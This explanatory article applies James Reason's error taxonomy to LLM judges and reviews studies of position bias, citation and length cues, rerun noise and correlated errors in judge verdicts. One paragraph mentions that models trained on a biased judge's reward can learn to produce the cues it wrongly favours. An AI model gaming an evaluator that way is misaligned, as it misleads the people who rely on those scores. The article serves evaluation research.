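# Rule-based mistakes in LLM judges: misapplied rubrics and surface-triggered shortcuts

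## Reason's account of rule-based mistakes, and what an LLM judge does

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM judge is a language model used to score answers or choose between them, usually answers that other language models wrote. Developers use LLM judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because much of what language models produce, such as essays, advice and summaries, has no single correct wording to check against. The judges' verdicts are often sensible, but they also change with things that should make no difference, such as which answer comes first, how long it is, whether it cites an authority, or which model wrote it.

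James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, described a pattern in people that looks similar. A person learns a rule that usually works, then applies it to a case where it does not hold. Reason called this a rule-based mistake. He was writing about people, mostly at work in hospitals, cockpits and control rooms, so applying his account to language models is an interpretation, and it fits some of their errors better than others.

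### Slips, mistakes and the three levels of performance

Reason's working definition of error is any occasion when a planned sequence of mental or physical activities fails to reach its goal for reasons other than chance. Darby (2014), in *Error Messages*, a review of Reason's late book *A Life in Error*, repeats his two test cases. A pedestrian hit by falling space debris while crossing the street has made no error, and a golfer whose sliced ball bounces off a tree onto the green still hasn't played correctly.

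Reason calls an error a slip when someone's actions depart from a sound plan (or a lapse, when memory is at fault), and a mistake when the actions follow the plan but the plan is inadequate for the goal. His interest in the subject began with a slip in the early 1970s, when his cat howled to be fed while he was making tea and he spooned cat food into the teapot. Mistakes are harder to catch, because someone who checks their actions against the plan will find that they match. Darby quotes Reason's remark that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods, and that people may still argue about them afterwards.

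Two nuclear incidents in the United States showed that this division was too coarse. JoHo's *skill based rule based and knowledge based performances chapter 3*, a study guide to the same book, summarises both. At Oyster Creek, the operators took the water level in the annulus, a ring-shaped space around the reactor core, for the level above the fuel. The two levels are usually the same, but this time they differed, and the water had fallen very close to the fuel elements. An alarm sounded three minutes after the error, but half an hour passed before anyone discovered it. At Three Mile Island, a panel light showed that a valve was closed when it was open, and the operators relied on the light. In both cases the operators misjudged the state of the plant, which is characteristic of a mistake, but they did so by trusting the reading that had always served them, much as a person in a slip falls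 back on a habit.

Reason classified such errors using a scheme from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer, who had distinguished three levels at which people control their actions. *Cognitive error analysis in accident and incident investigation in safety-critical domains* (Busse, 2002) describes these levels carefully.

At the skill-based level, a person forms an intention and then carries it out smoothly without conscious control. At the rule-based level, the person is in a familiar kind of situation and consciously puts together a course of action under a stored rule, which may come from experience, someone else's instructions or earlier planning. At the knowledge-based level, no stored rule is available, so the person has to state a goal, think up plans and test them, either mentally or by trial and error. In JoHo's example of driving, steering and changing gear are skill-based,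 dealing with other road users is rule-based, and finding another way round unexpected roadworks is knowledge-based.

According to Busse, people working at the rule-based level can generally report the rule they used, but they may not know which cue triggered it. For example, a doctor can explain how to treat influenza but may be unable to say what made a particular patient seem to have it.

Rasmussen also named the kind of information that works at each level. Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) pairs signals with skill-based behaviour, signs with rule-based behaviour and symbols with knowledge-based behaviour. A sign indicates some state of the environment and, by convention or experience, activates a stored response. People can use signs quickly because they don't need to work out why the sign and the state go together, but they can respond wrongly when the two stop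 matching, as the water levels did at Oyster Creek.

Reason placed slips and lapses at the skill-based level, and mistakes at the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. The two kinds of mistake differ in whether the person had a ready-made solution available. He gives medical examples in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. A physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who makes no adjustment because they don't know that kidney patients need one has made a knowledge-based mistake. The last two errors may leave the patient with the same wrong dose, so the outcome alone doesn't show which type of mistake was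 made.

### Three forms of rule-based mistake

Reason's chapter describes people as "furious pattern matchers". When they face a problem they had not planned for, they look for a familiar pattern and apply whatever rule goes with it. This can go wrong in three ways.

A person can misapply a good rule by missing signs that the case is an exception. Reason's example is a general practitioner who, during a flu epidemic, sees a child with a fever and fails to identify meningitis. The rule "fever during an epidemic means flu" usually gives the right diagnosis with little effort, but it doesn't fit this child.

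A person can also apply a bad rule. Before the 1988 Clapham rail disaster in London, a technician rewiring a signal box had a habit of bending old wires out of the way instead of removing them. He used it in exactly the situation it was meant for, but the habit itself was faulty. Paying more attention to the job would have helped only if it had made him question his usual way of working.

The remaining possibility is failing to apply a good rule. Reason writes that standard operating procedures usually contain good rules, and that not complying with them can be an error, a violation, or both. He uses "violation" to mean a deliberate departure from the procedure, and he began treating violations separately after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, in which operators knowingly continued a test outside safe limits. An error can be explained by how people process information, while explaining a violation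 also requires looking at motives and institutions.

These forms need different remedies. The doctor needs a prompt to look for signs of meningitis, the technician needs a different rule, and the worker who skips a procedure may need one that is easier to follow.

### Why strong rules win

Reason traces the form of most errors to two tendencies, which Busse reports as similarity matching and frequency gambling. In similarity matching, a situation brings to mind stored knowledge that resembles it. In frequency gambling, when several items resemble the situation about equally, the one the person has used most often tends to come to mind. Reason treats both as basic mental operations that occur at all three levels of performance.

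They matter most when the mental processes that a correct response needs are incomplete, because of inattention, forgetting, ambiguous evidence or lack of knowledge. Reason calls this underspecification. The mind then defaults to a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context, rather than a random one.

Reason's chapter illustrates the mechanism with a children's game. One player asks another what tree an acorn comes from (oak), what noise a frog makes (croak), and more questions with the answers "joke", "cloak" and "smoke". The last question is what you call the white of an egg. Most people answer "yolk", because the rhymes have primed the sound and the word is strongly associated with "egg". One right answer, "white", is already in the question, which is unusual, and the other, "albumen", is a rare word. The wrong answer fits the pattern of the game better than either,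 and anyone who knows the game can predict it.

Reason thinks the default is sensible on the whole, because a response that has often worked in similar circumstances is a reasonable guess. It also takes little effort. People strongly prefer quick, automatic processing to slow, deliberate work, even when the problem demands the slow kind, and he adds that they are not always aware of how much they rely on it. Johnson, in *GEMS*, a set of teaching notes on Reason's model, says people would rather use a rule, even a wrong one, than go to the effort of working at the knowledge-based level.

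Reason's phrase "strong-but-wrong" comes from this. Josie King Foundation's *Types of Errors* defines it as erroneous behaviour in keeping with past practice rather than current circumstances. Reason applies it to more than rule-based mistakes. In the table that compares error types in his *Human Error* (1990), both skill-based and rule-based errors are largely predictable and strong-but-wrong, while knowledge-based errors are variable. One strong-but-wrong slip killed six people in 1982, when the driver of a double-decker bus in Wales took a route he normally drove in a single-decker and hit a low railway bridge. He told the inquest that he had not had in mind that he was driving a double-decker. His slip was a habitual action rather than a strong-but-wrong rule like the diagnostic rule in the meningitis case.

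The same table has two more contrasts. Skill-based and rule-based errors may be numerous, but they occur on a small share of the occasions when they could, whereas knowledge-based errors are few but common relative to the opportunities for them. People also usually detect their own slips fairly quickly, while rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes are hard to detect and often come to light only when somebody else steps in. According to JoHo, strong-but-wrong errors make up a larger share of experts' errors than of novices' errors.

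### The sub-types of 1990

Under the misapplication of good rules, *Human Error* lists first exceptions, countersigns and nonsigns, informational overload, rule strength, general rules, redundancy and rigidity. These are best read as overlapping reasons why an exception goes unnoticed, and several can operate at once. The flu epidemic can illustrate most of them.

A first exception is the first case in which a rule that has worked many times fails. After three weeks in which every feverish child had flu, the doctor has had no chance to learn a narrower rule such as "fever means flu unless the neck is stiff". People often learn the narrower rule only by getting a case wrong.

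The same patient can show three kinds of evidence: signs, countersigns and nonsigns. The fever is a sign, because it satisfies the condition of the flu rule. A stiff neck or a rash that does not fade under pressure is a countersign, because it shows that the usual rule does not apply. The colour of the child's coat is a nonsign, which bears on no rule and only adds noise. People can notice a countersign and still explain it away, for example by supposing that the child's neck is stiff from sleeping awkwardly.

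Informational overload makes countersigns harder to find. A real consultation contains more information than anyone can take in, so the doctor attends to only part of it, and that part may meet the conditions of several rules.

In Reason's account, rules compete to explain a situation, and a rule is stronger the more often it has succeeded before. A strong rule that only partly matches the situation can beat a weaker rule that fits better. General rules have an advantage because they apply to common situations, so people use them more often than the exceptions. Experience also teaches people that much of the available information is redundant, because a few features usually carry most of what is useful. They stop looking closely at the other features, where a rare countersign (a cue that the general rule does not apply) is likely to be.

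Rigidity means continuing to use a rule after it has stopped being the best one, or even a workable one. The classic demonstration is a set of puzzles about measuring water that the psychologist Abraham Luchins used in the 1940s. In one, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice (127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100). After several puzzles with the same solution, people get jars that hold 23, 49 and 3, with a target of 20. Many use the same formula (49 − 23 − 2 × 3 = 20), although A − C is simpler (23 − 3 = 20). In a later puzzle, the jars hold 28, 76 and 3, and the target is 25. The practised formula now gives 42, while A − C gives 25, and some people get stuck on this puzzle who would have found it easy without the earlier practice.

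Reason divides bad rules into two groups. In an encoding deficiency, the "if" part of the rule omits or misdescribes some feature of the situation. In an action deficiency, the "then" part is at fault. Rules in this second group may be simply wrong, clumsy but workable, or inadvisable, meaning that they serve the immediate purpose but lead to trouble when used repeatedly. Bending back the wires at Clapham seems to have followed an inadvisable rule.

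Busse objects that the scheme stays at a high level and gives the analyst limited guidance on which factors produced a particular error, so people tend to treat it as a classification rather than an explanation. She also cites a 1992 comparison of techniques for identifying human error, in which Rasmussen's framework was rated lowest on all but one criterion. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, raises a more practical difficulty about classifying spreadsheet errors. Researchers developed the division into skill, rule and knowledge by observing experienced professionals at work. To know whether someone was applying a rule or reasoning from general knowledge, an analyst normally has to hear them think aloud, so Panko considers it questionable to sort errors by looking only at the finished product. An LLM judge's verdict is also a finished product, though it sometimes comes with a written explanation.

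### What an LLM judge does

A judging run begins with an ordinary program that assembles a prompt, the text the model will receive. The prompt contains an instruction to act as an evaluator, the original question, and one or two answers under neutral labels such as "A" and "B". It may also include a reference answer known to be correct, or a rubric, a set of written criteria that often has a scored scale. For example, a summary might score 5 if it covers every main point and adds nothing false, 3 if it misses one main point, and 1 if it contradicts the source. The prompt usually ends by specifying the verdict's format so that a program can read it.

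The model then generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given everything before it. Depending on the prompt, the model either gives its verdict immediately or writes out its reasoning first. Any reasoning it writes becomes part of the text on which the verdict depends. Finally, the program extracts the verdict, a number or a label, and discards or stores the rest.

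This procedure does not separate the merits of an answer from its other features. The model receives the answers' order, headings and length in the same stream of text as their facts and arguments, and any of these can alter the probabilities. A surface cue is a feature that can sway the verdict without bearing on quality. If the prompt includes an instruction to ignore such cues, the model receives it as part of the same text.

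LLM judges are used in two main ways. One is scoring, in which the model sees one answer and returns a number. Evaluators sometimes also use the probabilities the judge assigns to each score. For example, if a judge gives a probability of 0.1 to a score of 3, 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.3 to a score of 5, the weighted average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. Weighted averages can distinguish between answers that would otherwise all get a 4. Scoring needs only one call to the model per answer, and evaluators can add new answers later. However, a judge may give nearly every answer a 4, or use a 4 to mean different things for different questions.

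In pairwise choice, the model sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. This avoids having to define what a score of 4 means and often makes small differences easier to detect. It also takes more model calls. Comparing ten systems takes 45 calls per question, or 90 if the evaluator runs each pair in both orders. The result is only relative, so the winner of a pair may still be a poor answer. The verdicts can also be inconsistent, as when a judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

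To turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking, evaluators commonly fit a strength s to each system, such that system i beats system j with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)). Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, and an advantage of one unit gives about 73%. If the judge favours a surface cue, systems whose answers often contain it will receive higher strengths, and evaluators won't be able to tell why from the fitted numbers.

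By 2026, developers use LLM judges for much more than leaderboards. Judges grade open-ended benchmarks, compare a new version of a product with the old one before release, filter training data, pick the best of several candidate answers, and check the records of AI agents for rule-breaking. Developers also use their verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever scored well. A biased judge misleads people who read its benchmark results, and when its verdicts are the reward, the model in training can also learn to produce the cues the judge wrongly favors.

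### Accuracy, position consistency and robustness rate

Three measures recur in research on judge errors. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a reference, such as an answer known to be correct or the choice of human experts. Position consistency is the share of answer pairs on which the judge picks the same answer after the evaluator swaps their order. Robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the evaluator adds a surface cue.

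Suppose a judge compares five pairs of answers in three runs. In the table, A and B refer to the same answers regardless of their order in the prompt. A comes before B in the first run, and B comes before A in the second. The third run returns to the original order, but the evaluator adds an invented, irrelevant citation to whichever answer the judge rejected in the first run.

| Pair | Better answer | First run | Order swapped | Citation added |
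|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | A |
| 3 | A | A | B | B |
| 4 | A | A | B | B |
| 5 | A | B | B | B |

In the first run the judge is right on pairs 1 to 4, so its accuracy is 80%. Swapping the order leaves its choice unchanged on pairs 1, 2 and 5, so its position consistency is 60%. Adding the citation leaves its choice unchanged only on pairs 1 and 5, so its robustness rate is 40%.

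On pairs 3 and 4 the judge chose whichever answer came first, which in the first run happened to be the better one. Swapping the order lowers its accuracy on the same five pairs from 80% to 40%, so an evaluator who had tried only one order would have reported either figure depending on an arbitrary choice. On pair 5 the judge chose the same wrong answer in both orders. A judge that always picked the longer answer would have a position consistency of 100%, whatever the quality of its choices.

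Accuracy is also only as good as the reference. If the human experts favor longer answers too, a judge with the same bias will look accurate.

Many judges sample their output randomly, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs. Evaluators therefore need to compare the robustness rate with a repeat baseline, which is how often the judge gives the same verdict when they run the identical prompt twice. A robustness rate of 88% points to a real effect of the cue if the repeat baseline is 99%, but it could be almost entirely noise if the baseline is 89%.

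## Telling a rule-based mistake from a slip or a lack of knowledge

A single wrong verdict doesn't show whether a judge misapplied a rule, lacked knowledge or went wrong by chance on that run. Accident investigators have the same difficulty with people. But an evaluator can run a judge on the same case repeatedly and change one detail at a time, which nobody can do with a doctor or a signal technician. Applying Reason's categories to LLM judges still takes some interpretation, but each category suggests a different pattern of behaviour that evaluators can check for.

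An error that resembles a slip should appear in some identical runs and not others, so averaging many runs should remove it. Rule-based mistakes and errors due to missing knowledge should both recur across runs. To tell these two apart, an evaluator can add or remove a surface cue while keeping the content of the answers unchanged. A rule-based mistake should appear when the cue is added and disappear when it is removed, whereas an error due to missing knowledge should persist without the cue because the cue wasn't causing it.

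### One pair of answers through the three tests

Suppose a judge compares two answers to the question of when Swiss women gained the vote in national elections. Answer X gives the correct year, 1971. Answer Y gives 1959, when Swiss men rejected the change in a referendum, and ends by citing a journal article that does not exist. The judge sees X first and picks Y.

For the repeat test, the evaluator runs the same prompt 20 times. For the removal test, they delete only the citation and run the prompt 20 more times. For the addition test, they add a different invented citation to the version without one, to see whether the error returns. Almost any change to a prompt can alter a verdict, so they also run a control in which they replace the citation with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. As a further check for missing knowledge, they delete the citation and put the correct date in the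 prompt. They keep X first throughout because changing the order would introduce a second cue.

The table gives invented results for four judges. Each number is how many of the 20 runs pick the wrong answer, Y.

| Likely explanation | Original prompt | Citation removed | New citation added | Neutral sentence added | Correct date supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Missing knowledge | 18 | 18 | 18 | 17 | 1 |
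| Rule-based mistake | 18 | 2 | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Missing knowledge and a cue | 18 | 11 | 18 | 11 | 1 |

A judge with the slip pattern usually picks X, so a majority vote over the 20 runs corrects its occasional errors. Neither voting nor deleting the citation helps the judge that lacks the date. The judge with the rule-based mistake reliably picks X until a citation appears on Y, and the neutral sentence doesn't change its choice.

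The case in the last row is probably common. Without the citation, this judge is close to guessing, so it bases its decision on the citation. This resembles what Reason called underspecification, with the judge using the citation in place of the missing date. Supplying the date corrects the error, but so would removing every invented citation from the answers, so the error shouldn't be attributed to a single cause.

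### What identical reruns change

A judge can give different verdicts on identical inputs even at temperature zero, where it takes the most probable token at every step. Evaluators often choose this setting because they assume it makes verdicts repeat. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 500 difficult prompts, each with the same two answers every time. Rerunning the unchanged set-up changed the result (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts but moved the overall score by only about one point out of 100. Of the 105 prompts whose result changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

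That is close to the slip pattern, because the errors go both ways and mostly cancel. They are also concentrated in close calls. When the two answers had tied in a separate run, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when the difference had been large.

Noise varies widely between judges and between prompts. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero and found that 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to return only a label, without reasoning first, a rerun changed 5.6% of outcomes instead of 21.2%. An evaluator must therefore measure the repeat baseline for the exact judge and prompt in use.

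The reruns also have to be identical. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 50 comparisons per question with two small OpenAI models and reports that 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. But the order of the answers varied randomly between runs, and one of the judges tended to favour whichever answer came first, so the figure reflects both noise and position bias.

Averaging repeated scores doesn't remove errors that always go in the same direction. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 977 Brazilian exam essays several times each. Some judges were harsher than others by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Averaging each judge's repeated scores made them more consistent but no more accurate.

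### Supplying knowledge and changing cues

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give a clear case of missing knowledge. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three relevant passages but replied that they didn't contain the answer. The researchers gave the judge only this reply, and it found no error in any of three separate runs. When they gave it the passages as well, it reported that one of them contained a price range.

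A more capable judge could not have found that error from the reply alone. Kumar and colleagues tested judges on a larger collection of factual claims, with and without the source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Chance is 0.5. The worst judge with the documents scored 0.775, higher than the best judge without them at 0.587, although the judges' prices differed at least tenfold.

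But supplying the missing fact doesn't always work. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often fail to follow a reference answer that contradicts what they learned in training, and that this problem almost disappears when the two agree. If the judge in the Swiss example still picked 1959 after seeing the correct date, the evaluator couldn't rule out a problem with the judge's knowledge.

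Tests that change a cue need a control because even an irrelevant edit can change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, a difference within chance, so the changed answers alone don't show gender bias. When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical models against similar controls, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method can still detect real bias, since it found a clear effect of gender when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies. These models were answering questions rather than grading, but the same problem arises whenever someone edits a judge's prompt and counts how many verdicts change. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) applies this kind of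 control to judges, comparing their choices between the same two summaries with source labels, with placebo labels and with no labels.

### An audit of eight judges

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the answers the same and changed only the judge to see how a benchmark score would change. They tested eight judges: four Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model. Their main test of bias used LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges.

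Swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. Across the eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and the rate of position flips was −0.957, so the more accurate judges almost always changed fewer verdicts. Adding harmless padding to answers also biased the smallest Qwen3 model more than the MiniMax models, with bias measures of 0.547 and about 0.13 respectively.

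The correlation is strong, but it rests on eight judges from two families and one benchmark. Part of it is also arithmetic, because each LLMBar pair has one correct answer, so a judge that changes its verdict when the order changes must be wrong in one of the two orders. Position still mattered for the strongest judges, since the newest MiniMax model flipped on 14.7% of pairs.

Newer or larger judges were not reliably better. Going from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters raised Qwen3's accuracy on LLMBar from 0.463 to 0.617, with a smaller gain on a sample of human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only these two showed differences that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the largest Qwen3 model did slightly worse than the smallest (0.769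 against 0.779).

In the audit, pairs of judges also debated for up to three rounds. Pairing the smallest Qwen3 model with a much stronger judge raised the accuracy of the final decisions by about 0.3. But the program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict and didn't log how often this happened, so the gain may not have come from the debate.

### Why correlated errors defeat voting

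If position flips were just noise, voting over repeated runs should remove much of a judge's unreliability. Yang and colleagues tested this with the smallest Qwen3 model on LLMBar. Accuracy was 0.463 with one run, 0.475 with a majority vote over three runs, and 0.482 with a majority vote over five, so four extra runs per pair gained about eight correct verdicts out of 419.

The usual argument for voting assumes that errors are independent. In that case, a majority of five votes from a judge that is right 70% of the time would be right 83.7% of the time. For a judge that is right less than half the time, independent voting lowers accuracy, and it would have taken the Qwen3 model from 0.463 to about 0.431. Voting should therefore not have helped Qwen3, and the result shows that repeated votes hardly change accuracy in either direction.

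The audit explains this with a beta-binomial model. Let p be the accuracy of a single run and ρ the correlation between the errors of different runs on the same pair of answers. Each pair has its own probability q that a run will judge it correctly, and q varies across pairs according to a beta distribution with parameters

α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1.

The average of q is always p. For a given pair, the runs are independent and each is correct with probability q. The jury's accuracy is the probability that more than half of its K votes are correct, averaged over all pairs.

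When ρ is close to 0, s is large and every pair has a q near p. The judge is about equally likely to be right on every pair, so voting helps if p is above one half. When ρ is close to 1, s is close to 0 and nearly every q is close to either 0 or 1. The judge gets some pairs right on almost every run and others wrong on almost every run, so a majority vote usually gives the same results as a single run. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.95, a jury of five has an accuracy of 0.700 under the model, so voting gains nothing. Even at ρ = 0.7, the jury reaches only 0.706.

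Correlations on LLMBar ranged from 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and from 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax. The beta-binomial model's predictions of jury accuracy were typically off by 0.008, compared with 0.078 for a model that assumes independence. The beta-binomial model had an advantage because the researchers estimated ρ from the votes themselves, but the difference is large.

The audit doesn't report how often verdicts change when a comparison is repeated in the same order, but these correlations can help estimate it. Two runs with accuracy p and error correlation ρ disagree with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). For the smallest Qwen3 model, this is between 1% and 3%, while 32% of its verdicts changed when the order was switched, so most of its position flips can't be slips. Noise may account for more of the MiniMax models' flips, since their runs were less alike.

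Using different models as judges helps less than one might expect because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another. A common formula converts k judges with an average error correlation φ into k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) effective independent votes. With φ = 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges of the same quality. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

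More accurate judges can share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was between 91% and 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three amounted to about 1.4 independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found higher correlations among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues confirm the link with accuracy, but in their data the errors of judges from different companies were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company.

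An error that remains after several judges vote is unlikely to be a slip, but voting can't distinguish a rule-based mistake from a lack of knowledge. The judges may all be responding to the same cue, or they may all lack the same fact, and only changing the cue or supplying the fact will show which is true.

### An earlier adaptation of Reason's levels

Zhao and Liu (2025), in *A Hierarchical Error Framework for Reliable Automated Coding in Communication Research*, also started from Reason's framework when they studied language models that sort texts into categories. They replaced his skill, rule and knowledge levels with layers for knowledge, reasoning and complexity. The complexity layer covers inputs with a complicated structure. They say the layers suit AI systems and don't directly mirror human cognition.

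The mix of errors depended heavily on the task. Knowledge errors made up 58.4% of the total when models assigned medical records to specialties and 73.4% when they looked for political bias in news articles. When the models identified the ruling in a legal case, 9.0% of errors were knowledge errors and 75.3% were reasoning errors. Prompts aimed at the main type of error raised accuracy on the medical task by an average of 11.2 percentage points across five models, but accuracy on the legal cases fell from 75.1% to 73.5%.

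The scheme has no layer for rules. A model that assigns every record mentioning the heart to cardiology, including those that belong under heart surgery, could lack knowledge of the difference between the specialties or rely too much on one word. Zhao and Liu would probably count this as confusion over the boundary between specialties, which they class as a knowledge error. They sorted errors by examining wrong outputs, so they faced the difficulty Panko raised about classifying errors in finished spreadsheets. Deleting the word "heart" from a sample of records and running them again would have given them more evidence about the cause.

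### Objections to the analogy

The most obvious objection is that a language model may not contain rules in Reason's sense, which have an "if" part and a "then" part and compete with each other. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside three open models when a surface cue changes a score. At each layer, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers, and each kind of cue shifted those numbers in a characteristic direction. Adding that shift to an input without the cue lowered the score as if the cue were present, and subtracting it from an input with the cue brought the score close to normal. A random shift of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

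This partly supports the objection. The shifts come in degrees and overlap, so they are not much like a list of separate rules. Using the shift for the wrong cue had much more effect than using a random one, though less than half the effect of using the right one. However, the cues do have distinct internal effects that change the verdict, so it is meaningful to say that a judge responds to a citation in particular.

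James Reason separates slips from mistakes by looking at the person's plan, but it is unclear what an LLM judge's plan would be. Suppose a judge prefers the longer answer despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore length. If the plan is that instruction, the judge failed to carry it out, and the error is a slip. If the plan is whatever way of judging the model learned in training, the judge carried it out, and the error is a mistake. The verdict gives no basis for choosing between these descriptions.

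Many of the slips Reason described were predictable, like the bus driver's at the low bridge. A judge with an equally ingrained habit would repeat its error on every run, so the repeat test would not identify it as a slip.

The reply to all three objections is that the tests concern behaviour. An evaluator can check whether an error recurs, whether it follows a cue and whether supplying a missing fact corrects it, without settling what a model intends or how it stores what it has learned. The remedy also depends on the results: more runs for noise, better source material for missing knowledge, and control of the cue for a rule-based mistake.

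In these tests, the terms mean less than they do in Reason's work. A "rule" becomes a stable link between a cue and a verdict, and a "slip" becomes random variation. The tests also don't show whether a good rule was applied in the wrong place or the rule was bad all along. To find out, an evaluator needs to know how the cue relates to quality in ordinary cases. A judge that favors an answer for an invented citation is misapplying a generally good rule if answers with citations are usually better than answers without them, but following a bad rule if they are no better.

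## Preferring an answer for its position

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. It is easy to study because an evaluator can swap the order of two answers without changing their wording.

A judge that sees a pair of answers in both orders and must choose one each time can pick the same answer twice, the first position twice, or the second position twice. If it picks a different answer after the swap, it therefore looks like it prefers a position, even when the change happened by chance. To distinguish chance from preference, the evaluator needs totals over many pairs and a rerun of the unchanged prompt. The table gives invented results for four judges on 100 pairs.

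| Judge | Same answer in both orders | First place both times | Second place both times | Verdicts changed by a rerun in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-place preference | 70 | 28 | 2 | 2 |
| Last-place preference | 70 | 2 | 28 | 2 |
| Plain inconsistency | 70 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Preference that varies by pair | 70 | 15 | 15 | 2 |

All four judges have a position consistency of 70%. The inconsistent judge changes as many verdicts on a rerun in the same order as it does after a swap, so order isn't affecting it. The judge in the last row has the same even split of flips, but its verdicts hardly change on a rerun, so order does affect it, in a direction that depends on the pair.

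### Early findings

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 open-ended questions twice to produce pairs of very similar answers. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Nearly all the inconsistent verdicts favoured the answer shown first. But Claude-v1 was partly favouring the label "Assistant A". When they renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and it favoured the second answer more often than the first.

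*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from ChatGPT and a smaller model, Vicuna-13B, using ChatGPT and GPT-4 as judges. The prompt told both judges not to let the order of the answers affect their judgment. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 favored the first answer instead, and Vicuna won 51.3% when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second.

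In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 15 judges, first checking that their verdicts were repeatable. The most capable judges gave their most common verdict on more than 95% of identical reruns, but even the best had a position consistency of only 82% on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' question set. The direction of the bias also varied by task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no net preference on MT-Bench but clearly favoured the second answer on DevBench, a set of software development tasks.

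### Size of the effect in 2025 and 2026

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 21 judges released up to March 2026. It measured how far the share of wins for the answer in one position departed from one half. The figure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B, with 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4. For 16 of the judges, the paper also counted how often the verdict changed when the two answers were swapped. The median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. The tests were run with the models' built-in reasoning switched off, which may have affected these figures.

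Smaller judges change their verdicts more often when the answers are swapped. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four open models with up to 8 billion parameters and found flip rates of 31.5% to 50.4% on JudgeBench. Noise doesn't explain these flips, because on a sample of 100 pairs, repeating the same order changed no verdicts for any judge, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports flip rates from 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76.2% for the older Llama 3 8B. The smallest model in the audit described earlier had a flip rate of 32.0%.

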